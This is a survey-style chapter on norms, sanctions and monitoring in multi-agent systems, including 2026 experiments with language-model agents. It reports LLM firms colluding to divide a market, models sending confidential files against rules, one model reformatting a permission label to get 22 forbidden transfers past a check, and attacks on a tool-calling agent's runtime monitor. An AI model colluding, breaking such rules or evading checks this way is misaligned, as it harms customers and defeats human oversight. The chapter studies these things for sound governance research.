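The result for static norms comes from earlier work by Shoham and Tennenholtz, and Huang and colleagues prove the other three. They measure a system's size by its number of states, so synthesis takes time exponential in a number that state explosion already makes large. A designer can therefore expect automatic synthesis to work for small models, or for larger ones with a convenient structure.

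Huang and colleagues still consider the result encouraging, because it limits how many normative states a solution can need. The search always ends, and if it finds no solution, no hard norms of this kind can achieve the objective. The designer then has to change the agents, the environment or the objective.

Checking a proposed set of norms takes much less computation than finding one. The verifier combines each state of the environment with each normative state and uses ordinary model checking. A norm requiring two consumers to take turns at most doubles the number of states. More expressive norms generally take more computation to verify or synthesise, as Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a special issue edited by Villata (2018).

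### Working out which norms are in force

An agent that joins a running system cannot deliberately follow a norm it doesn't know. Huang and colleagues assume that the new agent has a list of the possible normative systems and can observe part of what happens, but cannot see which normative system is in force.

Suppose the list contains turn-taking and the queue. A single producer serves all the consumers, and each consumer makes a new request as soon as it gets an item. Both systems then serve the consumers in the same order forever, so the newcomer cannot tell them apart.

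A newcomer can tell turn-taking from a queue if it is able to cancel a request and make a new one, because it then goes to the back of the queue but keeps its place under turn-taking. A newcomer that never cancels cannot tell them apart. An operator who wants every newcomer to recognise the norms can make turn-taking skip one consumer each time. With five consumers, the order becomes 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, which a newcomer can distinguish from the queue without cancelling a request.

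That solution has a drawback that Huang and colleagues do not mention. With four consumers, the order is 1, 3, 1, 3, so consumers 2 and 4 never get anything. The norms are now easier to recognise, but they no longer guarantee that every request succeeds. An operator who changes a norm for one purpose therefore has to check the other objectives again.

One of the two recognition problems is harder because the verifier has to keep track of more. It can test whether *every* newcomer will succeed by comparing two runs at a time and looking for a pair that stays indistinguishable. Testing whether a clever newcomer *can* succeed requires tracking the whole set of states that fit the observations so far. With 20 states there are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, but 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets. Huang and colleagues recommend trying the pairwise test first and using the other only if the first fails.

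They also assume that the newcomer obeys the norms once it recognises them. For later work, they suggest a version in which a forbidden action remains possible but has a cost for each agent.

### When a fine is high enough

Once violations have a price, the designer needs to know what agents are willing to pay. *Mechanism design* is the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. Bulling and Dastani (2011), in *Normative Programs and Normative Mechanism Design*, apply it to norms in these steps:

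1. The designer describes which runs of the system each agent prefers.
2. A *normative behaviour function* specifies which runs are acceptable for each combination of preferences.
3. The designer adds norms and sanctions to the environment.
4. The verifier finds the equilibria of the resulting system.
5. The norms and sanctions achieve their purpose if the agents' equilibrium behaviour leads only to acceptable runs.

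In *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani present a way to verify whether norms can be enforced on agents that follow their own preferences. Their journal article on the subject is *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016).

Two warehouse carts can serve as an example. Each can drive slowly past the packing table, as the norm requires, or fast. A fast cart delivers more boxes, but it delays the other cart. In this table, the fast cart's payoff comes first when only one of them speeds:

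| Fine for speeding | Both slow | One fast, one slow | Both fast | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5 | 8, 0 | 3, 3 | Both fast |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | Both fast |
| 4 | 5, 5 | 4, 0 | −1, −1 | Both slow |

Without a fine, a cart gains 3 by speeding, since it gets 8 instead of 5 if the other cart is slow and 3 instead of 0 if the other is fast. With a fine of 2, a cart still gains 1 by speeding, so both carts speed. The fine leaves them worse off and makes the packing table no safer. With a fine of 4, a cart loses 1 by speeding, so both carts drive slowly and neither is fined.

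The fine of 4 works only for these payoffs. If the second cart carries urgent parcels and gains 5 by speeding, it pays the fine and still gains 1, while the first cart continues to obey and gets 0. The fine also has to be enforced reliably. If a camera catches only half of the violations, a fine of 4 costs a speeding cart 2 on average, and both of the original carts would speed again.

### Revising fines from data

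Even a designer who knows what the agents want may not know how their behaviour will affect the whole system. In the Utrecht University thesis *Data-Driven Supervision of Autonomous Systems*, Dell'Anna (2021) argues that proving a specification correct is no longer enough for systems in changing environments. The designers' assumptions can become invalid, and a norm may stop serving the system's objectives. Since the agents belong to different owners, the operator often cannot repair them and has to revise the norms instead.

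Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, had already developed a method for revising fines. Each agent has a budget, which is the most it will pay to break the norm. In one of their examples, 60 percent of agents have a budget of 2, 30 percent have a budget of 3, and 10 percent have a budget of 0. The fine determines how many have a reason to break the norm:

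| Fine | Agents with a reason to break the norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 0% |

Raising the fine from 1 to 2 has no effect. To stop every agent, the fine must exceed the highest budget. The paper states in one place that a fine equal to that budget is enough, but by its own definitions an agent with a budget of 3 would still pay a fine of 3.

These percentages are upper limits, because an agent may want to break a norm and be unable to. A driver in a traffic jam cannot speed. The system therefore also needs data on what agents actually do, which it uses as follows:

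1. *Monitor.* It records the conditions, such as heavy traffic, whether agents obey the norm, and whether the system meets its objectives.
2. *Learn.* It updates a *Bayesian network*, a model of how these factors affect each other's probabilities.
3. *Evaluate.* If the probability of meeting the objectives under the current conditions is below a threshold τ, the fine needs to change.
4. *Choose a direction.* If the system does better when agents obey, it should reduce violations. If it does better when they disobey, it should allow more.
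5. *Choose a new fine.* It selects one of two strategies for this, described below, then enforces the new fine and returns to monitoring.

The simpler strategy, *synergy*, picks the nearest untried fine that should move violations in the right direction. The other, *sensitivity*, also estimates how far they need to move. If V is the current share of violations, the required change ΔV satisfies:

P(objectives met) + [P(met | violated) − P(met | obeyed)] × ΔV ≥ τ

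Suppose the fine is 2 and agents break the norm 80 percent of the time. The system meets its objectives with a probability of 0.9 when they obey and 0.4 when they do not, so the overall probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the threshold is 0.7, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.5 × ΔV ≥ 0.7. ΔV must therefore be −0.4 or lower, which means violations have to fall from 80 percent to 40 percent or lower. According to the table, a fine of 3 would reduce them to at most 30 percent, which is closest to the target.

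With a threshold of 0.85, violations would have to fall to 10 percent. The fine would go straight to 4 under sensitivity, but under synergy it would first be set to 3, which would not be enough. Both calculations assume that obeying and breaking the norm have the same effects after the change as before. That assumption may be wrong if, for instance, one speeding car is harmless on an empty road but twenty are not.

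### The ring-road simulations

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-lane ring road with 40 or 100 cars, with or without an obstacle. Each of these four sets of conditions can have its own fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives 4⁴ = 256 configurations. The two objectives are that the average trip takes less than 2.5 times its theoretical duration and that fewer than 10 percent of cars are at a standstill.

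Three of the four types of driver like to drive fast and will pay up to 2, 1 or 0 to do so. The fourth type, cautious drivers, prefers to go slowly. The researchers combined two speed limits (3 and 8 metres per second) with three populations: an even mix, one with 75 percent cautious drivers, and one in which 75 percent of drivers will pay up to 2. In each of the six scenarios, they started the search from every configuration and counted the steps until it found one above the threshold.

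| Search method | Average steps | Best scenario | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| All configurations within a total change of 8 | 209.44 | 174.45 | 236.44 |
| The 10 closest configurations | 31.48 | 8.73 | 59.44 |
| The 20 closest configurations | 36.25 | 15.02 | 52.48 |
| Synergy | 14.73 | 1.25 | 50.00 |
| Sensitivity | 4.98 | 1.67 | 14.13 |

In a live system, real drivers would spend each step under a fine that may not work, so needing five steps instead of 31 is a considerable improvement. Synergy is less dependable, since in two scenarios it needed more steps than trying the ten closest configurations.

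The hardest scenario combined mostly cautious drivers with the lower speed limit. Only 10 of the 256 configurations were good enough, and in three of the four sets of conditions they required some drivers to break the limit. On the emptier road with an obstacle, for example, the share of violations had to be between 9 and 17 percent. A system that regimented the speed limit could not have achieved this result. This also shows that the norm was poor, since traffic flowed best when some drivers ignored it.

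The simulations measured how fast the methods find a good enough configuration, but they don't guarantee that one exists in general. The researchers chose each threshold after looking at how well the 256 configurations performed, so a good enough configuration always existed, and the search ran until it found one. The number of configurations also grows quickly. With ten possible fines and eight sets of conditions, there would be 10⁸, or 100 million. Dell'Anna and colleagues list scalability as a question for future work.

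### What the operator has to know about the agents

The ring-road system learns how obedience affects traffic, but not what drivers want. Dell'Anna and colleagues give it the types of driver, their budgets and the share of each type. They also assume that it detects every violation. These are strong assumptions for an open system. If drivers with larger budgets arrive, the existing fines may no longer deter violations.

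An operator could try to infer budgets from behaviour. A cart that speeds when the fine is 2 and obeys when it is 4 has a budget of at least 2 and less than 4. To narrow that range, the operator would have to try a fine of 3. But obedience is evidence of a low budget only if the cart was free to speed, because a cart stuck behind another one obeys whatever its budget is. An agent built on a language model may not have a stable budget.

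Agents can also mislead an operator who learns from their behavior. If the operator is looking for the lowest fine that works, the carts could obey at a fine of 1 until the search ends and then start speeding again. Monitoring would detect this and restart the search, but the carts could do the same thing again. In the ring-road simulations, drivers respond only to the current fine and never try to influence the next one.

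An operator with less information can set the fine above any plausible gain, which requires knowing only an upper limit on what agents would pay. On the ring road, however, a very high fine would also stop the violations that kept traffic moving, and a faulty camera would do more harm to innocent drivers. *Formal Frameworks for Verifying Normative Multi-agent Systems* (2016) addresses the case where nobody knows whether agents will obey, and proposes a logic based on types of compliance as an alternative to mechanism design.

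Another option is to revise the norm as well as the fine. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2022) use records of past behaviour to rewrite prohibitions that have conditions and deadlines. In a traffic simulator, the revised norms were significantly better than the originals at distinguishing behaviour that helped the system's objectives from behaviour that did not. But the records only show how agents behaved under the old norms, and agents may behave differently under the new ones. For example, if the warehouse bans speeding past one packing table because most delays occurred there, the carts may start speeding past the next table.

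## Language-model agents under external rules

To set a fine, a designer needs some idea of what the agents want. That is hard to know for agents built on language models, because nobody can specify their reasoning in advance. Two experiments from 2026 put the rules in software separate from the models, as the original electronic institutions did for agents of unknown design. One tests whether fines can stop two firms run by language models from dividing a market. The other keeps the rules fixed and replaces the agents to see which properties of the system depend on the agents.

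In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the market experiment. They argue that training and prompts cannot guarantee how a capable model will behave once it has tools, memory and a reason to break the rules. They add that models that behave well alone may start to collude when they interact, which tests of a single model cannot reveal. They propose supplementing training with external incentives that make obeying the rules a model's best option.

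### A market worth dividing

In a Cournot market, firms decide how much to produce, and total output determines the price. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, use a market with two firms and two products. For each product:

price = 100 − total output / 2

A firm can make at most 100 units per round, at a cost of 40 or 50 each. Suppose that Firm 1 makes product A for 40 and product B for 50, and that Firm 2 has the opposite costs. The formula then gives these results:

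| What the firms do | Price of A | Price of B | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete: each makes 46.7 units of its cheap product and 26.7 of the other | 63.3 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 1,444 |
| Divide the market: each makes 60 units of its cheap product only | 70 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Divide the market, but Firm 2 also makes 20 units of A | 60 | 70 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

The first row shows the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output. Both firms gain from dividing the market, at their customers' expense. But each is then tempted to enter the other's half, so a division between profit-seeking firms is stable only if something deters them, such as fear of retaliation.

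Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that firms run by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided such a market without being told to. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built on that experiment. Each firm in their study is a language model prompted to maximise long-run profit. It is given the prices, quantities and profits from up to 30 past rounds, and keeps notes from one round to the next. The firms cannot send each other messages.

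### The governance graph

A *governance graph* lists the states that a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. The one in the experiment has five states:

| State | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | |
| Warning | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | Loss of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Clean rounds, or a credit for good conduct |
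| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
| Credited | None, but new concerns lead to another warning | The firm soon becomes active again |

A public file called the *manifest* contains the graph, the fines and the rules for applying them, and it stays the same throughout a run. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. Both firms receive a notice with their own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.
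2. The firms choose their quantities.
3. The *Oracle*, an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, searches the public market data for four warning signs. These are simultaneous changes in output, unusually similar output over several rounds, a product dominated by one firm, and a firm that concentrates on one product.
4. If the Oracle finds enough evidence, the *Controller* checks that the manifest permits the proposed sanction, and applies it.
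5. The market sets the prices, and the firms update their notes.

The Controller records every sanction in an append-only log. Each entry identifies the manifest and the rule behind the sanction, so an auditor can trace any fine to its reason.

This is mostly enforcement, because a firm can produce whatever it likes but must face the consequences. Only suspension is regimented, like the withdrawal of a role in ASL.

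Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which the sanctions should deter a purely selfish firm:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the example, Δπ is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356 per round. The lowest fine takes 35 percent of 1,800, or 630. If each round is treated separately, this fine deters a firm when the Oracle catches the division at least 57 percent of the time (356 / 630 ≈ 0.57). At the highest rate, which takes the whole profit, 20 percent would be enough. But a firm fined at that rate earns nothing in that round whatever it produces, so its only reason to compete is the prospect of leaving the fined state.

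### Results from 270 runs

The experiment compares this institution with two alternatives. In one, the firms have no rules. In the other, their prompts forbid collusion, market division and restricting output, but nothing enforces the ban. The models are GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each condition, for a total of 90 per condition.

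Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rate collusion in each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The rating depends on how far each firm specialises in one product and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium. They measure dominance by the sum of the squared market shares, which in the example rises from 0.54 under competition to 1 when the firms divide the market completely, an increase of 86 percent. An increase above 80 percent counts as severe.

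| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the average rating for all six pairs. If it had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

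The rules alone did not make the firms comply. In 81 of the 90 runs under the graph, at least one firm received a sanction, and the first sanction took effect around round five on average. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

These results are estimates from a sample. Severe collusion occurred in 5 of 90 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 2 to 12 percent if the runs are independent. A model checker would report the property "severe collusion never happens" as false after finding one such run. The graph makes collusion much rarer, which may be enough for a market regulator, but it doesn't guarantee that the next run will be free of collusion.

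The fines are also specific to this market, so an operator with other products or more firms would have to find suitable fines again. The researchers tried several versions in pilot runs, tested the best on a second family of models, and settled on one before collecting the final results, which protects the comparison from later adjustment.

### When a ban in the prompt is enough

The ban in the prompt made little difference on average, but its effect varied by model. The average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast firms and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that a written prohibition does not reliably bind models under pressure to maximise profit.

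However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fines. The ban is the same text in every round, while the graph's notices contain each firm's current standing and advice to "diversify across commodities". Diversifying lowers the collusion rating almost by definition, so this advice may account for some of the improvement. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

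Written rules worked much better in another experiment. In Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, a language model has to get a task done with a confidential file, which may not go to an outside organisation without approval. These are the results for 384 episodes under each condition:

| Rule in the prompt | Forbidden transfers |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
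| Brief rule | 27 |
| Detailed rule | 0 |

The detailed rule excludes obvious excuses. For example, it states that summarising or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction. Abdullah X notes that zero violations in 384 episodes is still consistent with a true violation rate of about 1 percent.

The results may differ partly because obedience requires different sacrifices. The model gets 10 points for using the outside specialist and still gets 9 if it asks for approval first. In the Cournot example, a firm that obeys gives up 356 of its 1,800 per round, and the prompt that states the rule also tells it to maximise profit. Sending a file is also a single act that the model can recognise as forbidden, whereas market division is a pattern that two firms create over many rounds. A prompt may therefore be enough for a clear rule that requires little sacrifice, but a designer should not rely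 on it where an agent gains a lot by breaking the rule.

### Collusion that the rating misses

Two firms could raise prices without dividing the market. Suppose each makes 38 units of the product that costs it less to make and 22 of the other. Total output of each product is 60, so both prices are 70, the same as under complete division. Each firm earns 38 × 30 + 22 × 20 = 1,580, more than the 1,444 it earns by competing. But the market shares and the degree of specialisation are slightly below their competitive levels, so the run gets a rating of 0.

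The Oracle would probably miss this too. Three of its four warning signs would look almost the same as under competition, and the fourth would appear only if both firms cut their output at the same time. The published results do not show whether any firms did this, because they include profits but not prices. Profits fell by 16 percent under the graph, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the fines. They acknowledge that firms may learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and propose searching systematically for such loopholes and revising the manifest.

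The collusion rating can also be too high. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that firms collude only if they would punish a partner who cheats, and that prices and market shares cannot show whether they would. A model might make only product A because its prompt lists A as cheaper to produce. The run would then be rated as severe collusion, even though neither firm was responding to the other.

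Tran and Yu test for punishment directly. They copy a running market, force one firm in the copy to cut its price, and compare the other firm's reaction with what it does in the original. In one example, both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut is to 1.63. If the rival matches the cut in the next round, cheating becomes less attractive, but if it stays at 1.81, it isn't enforcing anything. Among the untrained models they tested in a pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. In another test, two pairs of specially trained models charged the same high prices and earned the same profits, but only one pair punished cheating.

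They did not apply this test to the governance graph, so it is unclear what the fines suppressed there. The choice of remedy depends on the answer, because fines may break up a cartel that its members enforce, while firms that misread the market may only need better information. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, propose another remedy. They found prices up to 200 percent above the equilibrium level among language-model firms, and disrupted the collusion by forcing a few dominant firms to choose the most profitable response to their rivals' output. This remedy completely regiments those few firms and leaves the rest free.

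### Replacing the agents in a settlement

Unlike a regimented rule, a fine can have a different effect with each new model. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) reports experiments meant to identify which properties of a system hold whatever its agents do.

Copperhollow is a simulated mining settlement in which five agents have standing duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. An agent can change the settlement only by submitting each act to an institution. The institution checks the act against the actual state of the settlement, regardless of what the agent believes, and either enters it in a permanent ledger or refuses it with a machine-readable reason.

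The researchers chose five properties before the runs:

- There is only one accepted history.
- Every invalid act meets with a refusal and a reason.
- The ledger alone is enough to reconstruct each agent's duties.
- The institution never accepts the same work twice.
- The institution never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

The original agents are deterministic programs that store beliefs and act on them. Marsden and colleagues kept the institution fixed and interfered with the agents in four ways, in 114 runs including the comparison runs:

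| Interference | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|
| Removing the filter that decides which observations to remember | Stored beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021, and accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per run |
| Stopping all agents in the middle of a task and restarting them without their memories | They resumed accepted work 20 simulated minutes later |
| Replacing all agents with the language model deepseek-v4-flash | Accepted acts rose from 16–18 to 321–429 per run in quiet conditions |
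| Giving the agents false information | Agents that believed it made about 900 futile attempts per run |

All five properties held in every run.

The false information concerned a batch of goods that had never existed. Agents that trusted the source kept trying to use the goods all week, and the institution blocked all 5,455 attempts. Agents that distrusted the source rejected the claim and wasted no time on it. The institution kept the error out of the ledger, but only the agents' own judgement could prevent the wasted effort.

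The language model had even less to work from after a restart than the original agents did, because the program running it saved nothing. Its only information came from the institution. It still resumed its duties without repeating finished work, so the ability to recover came from the ledger, not from the agents' memory.

### What the institution did not provide

The five properties limit what the institution accepts, and agents that did nothing would satisfy them. In terms of operability, the institution secured safety, but liveness, meaning whether the work gets done, still depended on the agents. In the runs with and without the memory filter, every property held, but the settlement failed its weekly check on the water supply. The result was worse without the filter because the agents drew less water.

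The experiments did not really test every property. The language model claimed 2,581 times to have completed a duty, and every claim was true, so the institution never had to reject a false one. Marsden and colleagues therefore describe this property as having held without being tested under load. Similarly, no agent attempted an invalid act in any of the 21 runs that tested changes to the agents' memory and reasoning.

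In the comparison, the researchers' own agents did worse than the language model when another agent had reserved a resource. They tried to use it 42, 41 and 39 times in three runs, because their programs make no use of refusals, while the language model tried once, once and three times. Marsden and colleagues do not claim that the model understood the refusals, since three runs cannot rule out other explanations, such as its slower pace.

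An obvious objection is that the experiment only confirms what its designers built, since they programmed the institution to refuse invalid acts and it refused them. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to keep their records consistent, and still need to test whether they do so under load. The reply is reasonable for the 5,455 refusals and the restarts, where the agents did test the rules. It is weaker for false claims, because the agents made none and so did not test how the rules handle them.

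None of the agents tried to get around the institution. Marsden and colleagues damaged, replaced or misled the agents, but never rewarded them for finding a loophole. They leave open what a capable model would do with such a goal. They also tested only one language model, with three runs per condition, in a world they designed. Other researchers cannot yet repeat the experiment because the software that runs it is not public.

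### When the institution has poor evidence

An institution that checks acts against a simulated world has perfect information about that world, but real institutions often have to infer what happened. Marsden and colleagues studied this problem in a separate set of runs, in which saboteurs cut a mine's supports at night and a tribunal later tried to explain the collapse. This time they changed the institution and kept the same agents.

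One rule made the tribunal examine a rock face more closely if its condition had worsened suddenly. Without the rule, the tribunal blamed innocent agents in 44 of 107 cases of sabotage, compared with only 4 such verdicts with it. When the researchers deleted the information the rule needed from at least half of the cases, false blame returned to the level seen without the rule. The tribunal still delivered as many verdicts as before, so an operator who monitored only the verdicts would not have noticed the failure. One of the indicators meant to reveal problems even improved.

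The researchers also made the saboteurs' tool marks harder to read. When the marks were completely illegible, a tribunal that could consult the agents' beliefs blamed innocent agents in 60 of 102 cases, while a tribunal without that access returned "unexplained" in all 102. But when the researchers added a truthful eyewitness, access to beliefs helped the tribunal name the real culprit.

The file-transfer experiment by Abdullah X shows a similar weakness in a rule that blocks actions. One version of the software checked a permission label that the model could alter by reformatting the file, and it let 22 forbidden transfers through. Another version checked the file's original restriction and let none through. The fines in the Cournot market depend on the Oracle's evidence, just as blocking a transfer depends on what the software checks.

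### Why weaker models ruin a fishery

Marsden and colleagues contrast their result with GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024). In its best-known scenario, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If less than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

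Five agents that catch 10 tons each leave 50 tons, which grow back to 100. If they catch 12 tons each, the lake has 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they take everything. Piatti and colleagues measured how often the agents preserved a resource for 12 months, in this scenario and two similar ones:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% |
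| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% |
| Smaller models, such as Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 0% |

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per setup and confirmed the gap between large and small models. They also found that strong models in a mixed group can lead weaker ones to fish more carefully.

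In GovSim, the outcome depends heavily on the model, whereas Copperhollow's five properties held through every change of agent. Marsden and colleagues say this is because Copperhollow's institution enforces the properties they judge it by, while nothing in GovSim stops the agents from overfishing.

Suppose GovSim were changed so that software refuses any catch above 10 tons per agent. If the lake starts the month with 100 tons, the five agents take at most 50, at least 50 remain, and the lake is full again the next month. This invariant proves that the fishery survives with any five models, including greedy ones, which no number of test runs could establish. The rule does not ensure that any agent catches enough to live on.

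### Agents that write their own laws

A fixed limit requires a designer who knows the right number. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, lets the agents set the rules themselves in a version of GovSim. They write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the system then carries out every law that passes. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out if it cannot cover a shortfall from its savings. Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and counted the runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving:

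| Fish supply | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five agents | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |

Each figure comes from 40 runs. The improvement with plentiful fish is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for having made six comparisons.

When fish were scarce, the agents often proposed laws that would reduce demand by removing a member, but they rarely passed them. In a controlled test, the same law received 8 percent of the votes when the ballot named the agent that would have to leave immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would happen later. Starting with 100 units in the treasury raised survival under scarcity from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, usually without any removals.

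The system checks that no law creates or destroys money, so the accounts balance whatever the agents decide. It doesn't protect the fish unless a majority votes for that protection. The choice of model therefore still affects whether the community survives, even though the software reliably carries out the community's laws.

Which model performs best can also depend on the rules, even when the rules are reliable. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had the same models trade the same goods under five sets of market rules. On average, they achieved between 56.4 and 88.6 percent of the possible gains, depending on the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 81.0 percent when buyers and sellers bargained in pairs, but only 35.2 percent in a continuous auction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 33.2 percent in pairs and 81.4 percent in the auction. An operator who replaces the model or the rules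 therefore has to test the new combination, except for properties that the rules enforce on any agent.

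## Monitoring actions or checking results

Suppliers update their language models often, and testing every new combination of model and rules takes time. Two other forms of assurance do not depend on which model is in use. A monitor can check each action before it takes effect, or a program can check only what the agents produce. Researchers published detailed examples of both in 2026.

### Splitting a written rule into three parts

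*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that act by calling tools, for example to send a file or plan a flight. Its main example is an agent that arranges casualty evacuation for a military medical unit. One of the agent's written rules allows it to send a casualty's records only to facilities in an agreed medical-sharing scheme, and only if somebody has authorised the release for that person.

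A single call rarely breaks such a rule. The agent is allowed to store a record and to open a data channel to another hospital, but doing both can expose the record to someone who must not see it. The monitor therefore has to keep a history of calls and track where everything is.

A program between the agent and its tools turns each call and each result into an *event*, with a time, an actor, a tool, its arguments and any labels. The agent does not write these events itself, so they stay accurate even if an attacker has misled it. The designer splits the rule into three parts that all refer to this one stream of events:

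- *Content:* r is a casualty record if it has an official marking or if its text contains certain telltale words.
- *Place:* r is a casualty record → r is in a permitted system ∧ no path of open channels leads from r to a forbidden system.
- *Time:* an action brings r within reach of facility X → somebody authorised the release of r to X within the past 12 hours.

The content part comes first, because the other two apply only to casualty records. This is how the monitor would treat three calls in a simple case:

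| The agent's call | Place | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store a marked record in the medical system | The system is permitted | No facility comes within reach | Allowed |
| Open a channel from there to a coalition hospital | The hospital is permitted | Command authorised it two hours ago | Allowed |
| Open a channel from the hospital to a partner's system | A path now leads to a forbidden system | Nobody authorised it | Refused |

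The last call would let the record reach the partner through the hospital, although the call itself does not move the record. To refuse the call before it takes effect, the monitor first applies it to a copy of its model of the world and evaluates the rule there. The real call goes ahead only if the result permits it. This is regimentation, like that of AMELI's governors, but it takes into account the whole history and the current location of every record.

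Sometimes only one part detects the problem. If the agent sends a record to a permitted hospital under an authority for a different casualty, only the time part detects it. If the agent writes a "sanitised" summary that still identifies the patient, the summary has no marking, so only the content part can detect the problem.

### Paths that appear during operation

The place part is hard to write as an ordinary logical formula. A direct channel from system a to system b is simply open(a, b). A path through one other system is also easy:

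∃c: open(a, c) ∧ open(c, b)

Each additional system on the path needs another variable, so a formula covers paths only up to a certain length. No single formula in first-order logic, which has "for every object" and "for some object", covers paths of every length in networks of every size. Adding time to the logic does not help, because operators such as "at some point in the past" range over moments, not channels.

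This agent opens channels as it works, so a list of paths made in advance would soon be out of date. A formula that checks the current channels for paths through up to 20 systems would handle new channels, but could miss a leak through 21. The monitor avoids this problem by searching the current network for a path whenever a call affects the network. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that logics with recursion can express such paths, and that a bounded formula could work in a network of known size. Their argument is a good reason to check places separately, but it does not prove that every monitor must do so.

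The same search works for physical space. In one example, a landing zone must be at least 4 kilometres from a threat, unless terrain shields the zone. The monitor rejects a zone 3 kilometres away but accepts one at 2.5 kilometres, because the only route from the threat to that zone runs through shielding terrain.

### Combining certain and uncertain verdicts

Each part returns one of four verdicts, and the monitor takes the worst of the three:

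satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated

"Presumably" means that a verdict is based on a heuristic, such as the search for telltale words. If an unmarked file looks like a casualty record and a path leads from it to a forbidden system, the combined verdict is "presumably violated". The monitor passes such cases to a person under the default policy and refuses the call under the precautionary policy.

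Some rules apply only in certain circumstances. For example, an aircraft with the protective medical marking may not carry anything outside its medical function. In the paper's scenario, the agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the free text mentions ammunition. The violation is clear only when the marking, the text and the aircraft's position are considered together.

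Crossing the line is lawful in itself, so the place part of the rule must not treat it as a violation. Kekatos and colleagues make it a *guard*, a condition that must be true for the rule to apply. Adding a guard can prevent refusals but cannot cause them. When the monitor refuses the crossing, it reports the guard along with the parts that failed, so the operator can see why it refused.

### How well the monitor worked

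Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences of calls for the evacuation agent, and tested different combinations of the three parts:

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one part | 78% |
| Place and time | 56% |
| Time and content | 44% |
| Place and content | 33% |
| All three, default policy | 11% |
| All three, precautionary policy | 0% |
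| A check of each call without memory | 67% |

The check without memory also rejected a third of the legitimate sequences, while the other monitors rejected none. A second set of tests, for a supply convoy, gave the same results, but the researchers had modelled it on the first set, so it mainly shows that the method can be applied to another subject.

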